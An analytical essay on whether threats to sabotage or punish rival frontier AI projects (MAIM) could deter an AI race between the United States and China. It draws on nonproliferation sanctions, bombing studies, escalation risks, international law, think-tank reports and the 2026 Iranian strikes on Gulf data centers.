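Governments have also tried punishment, by cutting off aid and trade or by threatening to abandon an ally. The political scientist Nicholas Miller finds in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The threat of sanctions was weak before then, but Congress made it credible with laws that required the United States to penalize countries seeking nuclear weapons.

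Miller explains the poor record of sanctions as a selection effect. Suppose ten governments want a bomb, and seven of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions deters those seven, only the three with little to lose will start programs. If sanctions then fail against all three, a count of imposed sanctions would show three failures and no successes, even though the threat prevented seven programs. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found the emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

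South Korea shows how the threat can work. Its government began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials threatened to block financing for a nuclear power station and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea canceled the purchase in 1976 because it had so much to lose, including the American troops it relied on to deter an invasion from the North. This was compellence rather than deterrence, since the program had already begun.

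The threat failed in Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment program. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance, so it resumed large-scale aid in the early 1980s. It cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan had good reason to think that the United States would put other interests first. Miller (2019) recommends that governments give nonproliferation priority over their other disputes with a country, and that they lift sanctions promptly when it complies.

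If AI follows the same pattern, sanctions would work best on countries that have not yet begun a frontier project. The United States and China both already have advanced projects, and they are not allies, so neither can threaten to withdraw its protection from the other. Sanctions might still deter an intelligence recursion if leaders saw it as a new project they could choose not to start. If companies automate their research gradually, the recursion will look more like a program already under way.

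Miller's work counts programs that never started, whereas most studies of bombing count delays to programs that did, so the comparison doesn't show that sanctions deter better than the threat of attack. Fear of being bombed may also have kept some governments from starting programs, and those cases would be just as hard to identify.

### Denial and punishment in air campaigns

Wars allow a more direct comparison because air forces can use the same bombers for denial or punishment. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape examined 33 air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War. Some air forces tried punishment by bombing cities and economies, while others tried denial by attacking the enemy's forces and supplies until it could no longer expect to achieve its aims. Pape found that denial sometimes made governments concede, but punishment with conventional bombs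 almost never did, because governments at war will tolerate great civilian suffering. He made an exception for nuclear weapons, which can do far more harm.

Barry Watts, a defense analyst, objected in 1997 that wars are too complicated for a theory like Pape's to identify their causes reliably. The Kosovo war then fit the theory poorly, because Yugoslavia gave in after 78 days of NATO bombing in 1999 although much of its army in the province had survived. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded in 2001 that its president, Slobodan Milošević, gave in largely because he feared even heavier bombing of the country's infrastructure. But when Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested the theory statistically on bombing campaigns from 1917 to 1999, their results mostly supported it. Bombing worked more often when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference.

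In *Understanding Deterrence* (RAND, 2018), Mazarr generally prefers denial because forces standing directly in an aggressor's path send a clear message. The attacks on nuclear programs sent no such message beforehand. Israel had no force visibly blocking Iraq's reactor project, and Stuxnet worked only while nobody knew about it. Pape's results also apply imperfectly here, since he studied governments already under attack, and a government deciding whether to begin a project may weigh threats differently.

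### How AI projects differ from nuclear programs

All of the nuclear programs described here belonged to governments. Hussein could expand Iraq's program after the raid, and South Korea's leaders could cancel their French plant. But private companies run most frontier AI projects, so a government may not be able to decide alone whether a project continues after an attack.

AI also earns money. A nuclear weapons program produces nothing to sell, so a government that abandons one gives up security or prestige but little income. But commercial ties can also be a weakness. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that civilian nuclear power attracts monitoring and leaves a country more exposed to sanctions. An AI industry that relies on foreign chips and customers would be similarly exposed. However, no treaty forbids frontier AI as the Non-Proliferation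 Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, so suppliers have less reason to shun a project after an attack. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the attack on Osirak, whereas a chipmaker might be willing to sell replacements to an AI project that had been attacked.

Nuclear programs also grow slowly. Iraq's scientists expected to need more than a decade after the raid to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and the amount they needed did not change during that time. An AI project can replace its losses much faster, but a six-month delay that might matter little to a country seeking a bomb could end a country's lead in AI.

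The most important difference is that the leading AI projects are in nuclear-armed states. Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked their programs. The finding that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers is therefore little evidence of whether it would deter a strike on American or Chinese data centers. Even conventional retaliation can be daunting. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck warning that if the United States bombed North Korea's nuclear facilities as Israel had bombed Osirak, the North would invade the South.

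## How each threat could escalate

An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be an attack on a nuclear power. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. MAIM's supporters hope that sabotage could stay well short of war because the attacker would disable only one project and leave the rest of the country alone. Economic punishment looks gentler at first, but a government that relies on it has to continue until its rival gives in.

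### Whether an attack on the project looks limited

Suppose the United States bombed a Chinese data center because it believed an intelligence recursion was under way there. Chinese officials would have to guess whether more strikes were coming, even if American officials planned none. If the strikes stopped at one remote site, Chinese officials might believe an American promise to go no further. But crippling the whole industry would mean hitting dozens of sites, which would resemble the start of a war.

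The victim may also have trouble separating the AI project from its economy and armed forces. Delaney warns that an attack could therefore seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. In an op-ed described by Fortune (2026), the retired American general David Deptula argued that data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's missiles, aircraft, space systems and drones. If he is right, an attack on a large data center could look like an attempt to disable American forces before a war, which would give the United States a reason to fight immediately, before it lost the ability to.

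Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the U.S. Naval War College describe a similar mixture on the civilian side in an article for the Modern War Institute. They report that operators are refitting many conventional data centers to hold AI chips alongside ordinary processors. Companies plan to put 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Rural sites would reduce deaths from an attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues want. But Vogt and Kollars also consider a future in which much of the economy depends on a few dozen giant campuses. If 30 campuses supported 6% of a country's income, an attack that closed ten of them for a year would cost the country 2% of its income. Even if nobody died, that would be close to the harm of heavy trade sanctions.

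Cyberattacks seem less likely to start a war. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stuxnet supports this view. But attackers have struggled to predict what their cyber operations will do (Sulmeyer, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*). If sabotage does less than planned, the attacker may try something harsher. Sabotage may also do more damage than planned. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, at an estimated cost of $10 billion.

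The victim might also blame the wrong country. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russia did this secretly during a dispute over Taiwan, American officials might suspect China and retaliate against it. Anonymous sabotage may deter a racing state, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but it exposes every plausible culprit to retaliation.

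### The hair-trigger charge

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in their 2025 essay that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nobody could easily tell when a rival's AI was about to become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might misread what it saw. Waiting for better evidence would also be risky, because a rival that completed a superintelligence in the meantime might be able to prevent an attack. Sarah Kreps likewise thinks a long, ambiguous period before AGI would increase the risk of miscalculation.

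Even good intelligence agencies could raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has secretly begun an intelligence recursion. The deterring state's agencies would detect a real one 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Any alarm they raised would have only about a 32% chance of being correct. If a second, independent source with the same error rates agreed, the chance would rise to 81%. Waiting for that source would prevent most mistaken attacks, but the rival would gain extra months if the recursion was real. If two states watched each other for five years and neither began a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65%.

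Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these objections apply to any race to superintelligence, whatever policy governments adopt. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. They present MAIM as a way to replace improvised attacks with inspections, talks about red lines and mild first steps.

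This answers the charge that MAIM created the danger, but it doesn't show that adopting MAIM would reduce it, which depends on what governments would otherwise do. If Mazarr is right that neither government now expects a sudden shift in power, a public policy of sabotage could alarm both, because each would see the other preparing attacks. If they are going to panic anyway, they would be better off having agreed on limits beforehand.

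The two sides are also judging different versions of MAIM. Rehman and colleagues object to the basic threat of attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja include inspections and dialogue that would make it safer. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty and that more stable forms include verification. The hair-trigger charge is much stronger against the minimal form, which is also the one a government could adopt alone.

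"Hair-trigger" is still somewhat exaggerated. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles might have minutes to decide, but leaders worried about a recursion would probably have weeks or months. A data center can't fire missiles, so destroying a rival's does little to protect one's own from attack. That removes one of the worst pressures of a nuclear crisis, the fear of losing one's weapons by waiting. Some pressure to act quickly would return if the rival were about to finish hardening its project.

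### Whether a bid for superintelligence can justify self-defense

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They consider a bid for total dominance to be the coercive act and say rivals could regard it as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate way to preserve the balance of power.

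International law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. The traditional test, set out by the American statesman Daniel Webster in the 1840s, requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the developer may not be planning one. In 1981 the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, although Israel said an Iraqi bomb would threaten its survival.

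Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. International lawyers usually reserve "preemption" for a response to an imminent attack. Disabling a project that might produce dangerous weapons months or years later is a preventive attack, which is much harder to justify.

A defender of MAIM could reply that the old test assumes a state can still defend itself after it sees an attack coming. If a superintelligence could disarm a rival almost instantly, the rival would have to act before an attack was imminent. This argument is serious, but it applies only if superintelligence would probably leave other states helpless. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* casts doubt on this. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, yet it has not disabled Ukrainian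 society. An AGI might conduct cyberwar better than people do without leaving an enemy defenseless. According to the essay, an AGI would also have no reliable way around an air gap. Stuxnet's success at Natanz suggests that air gaps offer less protection than this implies, though disabling one plant falls far short of disarming a country.

A state could also cite the fear of losing control of AI, arguing that a rival's reckless experiment endangered everyone even if the rival had no hostile plans. That argument would be more convincing if the state had stopped similar work at home. If it was running its own recursion, other countries would reasonably suspect that it wanted to win the race.

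Disagreement about self-defense could itself cause escalation. The attacker would claim self-defense against superintelligence and the victim would claim self-defense against the attacker, so each would regard its own use of force as lawful and the other's as aggression. Even if norms changed as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, both governments would have to accept the new norm before it could restrain the victim's response.

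### Delaney's estimates

Delaney multiplies his probabilities for three claims to get a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows American AI. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur.

| Claim | Chance | Main reason to believe it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | China will understand AI better as the technology advances | Chinese officials may find talk of sudden dominance too speculative |
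| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | A government will take large risks to preserve its sovereignty | Starting such attacks would be psychologically and institutionally difficult |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | Americans would strongly prefer to avoid a major war | The United States might think China was bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

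These are one researcher's judgments, and there is no record of similar crises to check them against. They also depend on events, as Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

He calls the claims "largely independent" but also says that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second claim depends partly on the third. The figures can still be multiplied, because each is conditional on the earlier claims being true, but the last 60% must then describe how the United States would behave in cases where China had chosen to attack. Those may be the cases in which the United States looked likely to back down.

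Suppose there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down, and Chinese leaders can tell whether it would. They attack 80% of the time if it would back down and 30% of the time if it wouldn't. The overall chance of an attack is still 60%, but the United States now backs down after 80% of attacks. The combined chance rises from 25% to about 34%.

Delaney's figures imply about a 17% chance of a dangerous confrontation, in which China carries out damaging attacks and the United States refuses to back down. If Chinese leaders can read American intentions as well as they do in the example, the chance falls to about 8%. Some of these confrontations would end short of war, since the United States might respond with sanctions or rebuild. In the example, the risk depends heavily on whether each government can predict the other's response.

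The threat could also work without any attack. Delaney notes that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected that China would attack and that it would back down itself. An estimate that starts from the chance of successful attacks could leave out that outcome.

### How the risk differs for the United States and China

Delaney lists possible Chinese attacks in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The next steps are assassinations of AI researchers and conventional missile strikes, and the last are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across a wide area. He considers the severe options much less likely. He argues that moving slowly through such a list would give the two sides time to negotiate.

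China may have few options between computer sabotage and a nuclear strike. Its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach the continental United States, but China designed them to carry nuclear warheads. If it fitted one with a conventional warhead, American officers watching on radar could not reliably tell the difference. The United States has more options because it can attack China with conventional cruise missiles from aircraft and submarines.

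American conventional strikes would carry their own nuclear risk. China has several hundred warheads and the United States has several thousand, so Chinese leaders might fear that an attack on data centers was the first stage of an attempt to destroy their arsenal. If the strikes also damaged military communications, those leaders might worry that they would soon be unable to retaliate. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never had to keep that promise under such an attack.

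The threats also differ in credibility. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might dismiss a real one. China might then have to carry out an attack to be believed. Even if Washington wanted to meet a Chinese demand quickly, it might first need to force several private companies to stop. Chinese leaders could mistake that delay for defiance and escalate.

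### Planning for an American attack on China

Stokes now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His CNAS paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers what could happen if China took the lead. He assumes that AGI is close or already exists and examines four phases: both superpowers pursuing it, one about to build it, one possessing it, and both possessing it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight.

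The study makes nine recommendations, which do not include bombing. One is for the United States to conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China that would put AGI on the agenda.

But the options in Stokes's study included preventive strikes on data centers before China had developed AGI, according to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a report on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. He also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. At an online event in early September, he urged agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

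Most headlines did not distinguish between preparing for a decision and advocating an attack. Wilkins summarized Stokes's position as a call to consider military strikes. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* said the study proposed them. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to bomb data centers over how China might use them in the future.

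Chinese media quickly took up Hartung's criticism. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) put "reckless" in the headline of *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) and said the proposal used a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's study was not American government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. 看看新闻全球眼 quoted the Shanghai researcher Peng Jiahao in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) and attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety in the headline.

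These are media reactions, and Chinese officials might respond differently in a crisis. But they raise a problem for announcing an escalation ladder in advance, which works only if the racing state understands how to avoid an attack. Guancha's readers instead learned that an American think tank was discussing attacks on civilian buildings. A government's announcement would carry more weight than a think tank's study, so it would have to state much more clearly how China could avoid an attack.

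The CNAS study's findings also weaken the case for an early strike. The study concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. It also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, though it is becoming a higher priority in China. American officials who assumed that every large Chinese data center was part of a race to AGI could therefore attack one used for ordinary work.

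### How punishment could spread

An attacker that disables a project has achieved its aim and can stop, at least until its rival rebuilds. A state imposing punishment has no comparable stopping point. If the racing state endures the first sanctions, the punisher must either give up or cause more harm, and it can't tell from the project's condition how much more harm would make its rival stop.

The target can also impose sanctions of its own. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other several times in less than two weeks, to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American goods. China also restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors. In May the two sides agreed to cut the tariffs sharply. The dispute remained economic, and both governments could reverse most of it. They might be less willing to back down if they thought their survival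 was at stake.

Whether such an exchange settles down depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose the first move causes 10 units of harm. If every reply causes 80% as much harm as the move before it, the total never exceeds 50 units, but if every reply causes 120% as much, the tenth reply alone causes about 62. A government may intend an equal response, but its rival may see a larger one if it counts losses the government overlooked. Attacks on data centers could escalate in the same way, but each side would eventually run out of AI targets, whereas punishment can extend to ports, banks and power stations.

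Punishment also becomes more dangerous when a government has to enforce it with weapons. Customs officers can enforce a ban on imports, but a blockade requires a navy that is prepared to stop other countries' ships. If a captain refuses to turn back, the navy must either fire or let the ship through. An attack on a power grid makes restraint even harder because people may die when hospitals or heating systems fail.

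Other countries would suffer as well. In their article for the Modern War Institute, Vogt and Kollars give the example of Johor in Malaysia, where American, Chinese and other companies are investing heavily in data centers. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but think that during a regional war China might pressure the country to deny American companies access to their data there. Malaysia would then have to choose between two powerful trading partners over a dispute it had no part in.

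### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

The Iranian attacks that led the Emirates to revise their plans for Stargate show how punishment can reach bystanders. They were part of Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli attacks on its armed forces and senior leaders in February 2026. According to the Modern War Institute, Iran's attacks hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted services to banks and payment platforms. Customers without backups suffered much of the lasting harm.

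A month later, another strike damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. Vogt and Kollars argue in the Modern War Institute article that attacking data centers allowed Iran to punish important American companies and the local organizations that used them, and to threaten more attacks if its demands were not met.

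On that account, the strikes were punishment even though the targets were data centers. Iran's demands concerned the war, and it was not trying to stop Amazon from building a superintelligence. Its attacks harmed businesses and governments that might then press the United States to end the fighting. If Iran also hoped to cut off computing that American forces used, the strikes were partly denial in the ordinary military sense, but they were still not aimed at stopping an AI project. A strike can therefore have the same physical effect as a MAIM attack but send a completely different message.

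If China bombed American data centers to stop a recursion, American officials might remember the Gulf and assume that China wanted to hurt the economy. China would need to explain itself quickly, and the United States would need to believe the explanation.

The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence about how such a crisis would begin, because they came during a war that had already started. Iran also attacked data centers in smaller neighboring countries. A direct attack on the United States would probably have brought a much harsher response than damage to an American company's property abroad.

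### What exercises and models add

RAND has used role-playing exercises to study how officials might behave. In each of its *Day After AGI* exercises, a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing a crisis that signals a larger change in AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, players who thought the first state to build AGI would gain a major advantage urged more aggressive responses.

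That supports Mazarr's concession that leaders who expected a sudden leap might act rashly, even if they were wrong about the leap. But the finding is about what players recommended, and real officials might be more cautious.

RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times. Players acted as the principal members of the National Security Council and recommended an American response (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Four runs are too few to estimate how often a crisis would lead to war. Both exercises also focused on American decisions, so they offer little evidence about how Chinese leaders would respond.

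Root modeled both countries' choices mathematically, starting with a one-round game. Root then added powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition made competition and instability worse. Repeated rounds often help cooperation by giving players a chance to punish cheating, but in a race to AGI, an early success may decide who has the power to punish later.

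Each side's gains from sabotage are assumptions in the models, whereas an exercise can reveal that people value those outcomes differently. Players in MIRI's tabletop games secretly sabotaged each other, which resembles the result of the one-round game, but they may have done so partly because they were in a game. Leaders in a real crisis could lose their own cities through a mistake, and a tabletop game can't reproduce that fear.
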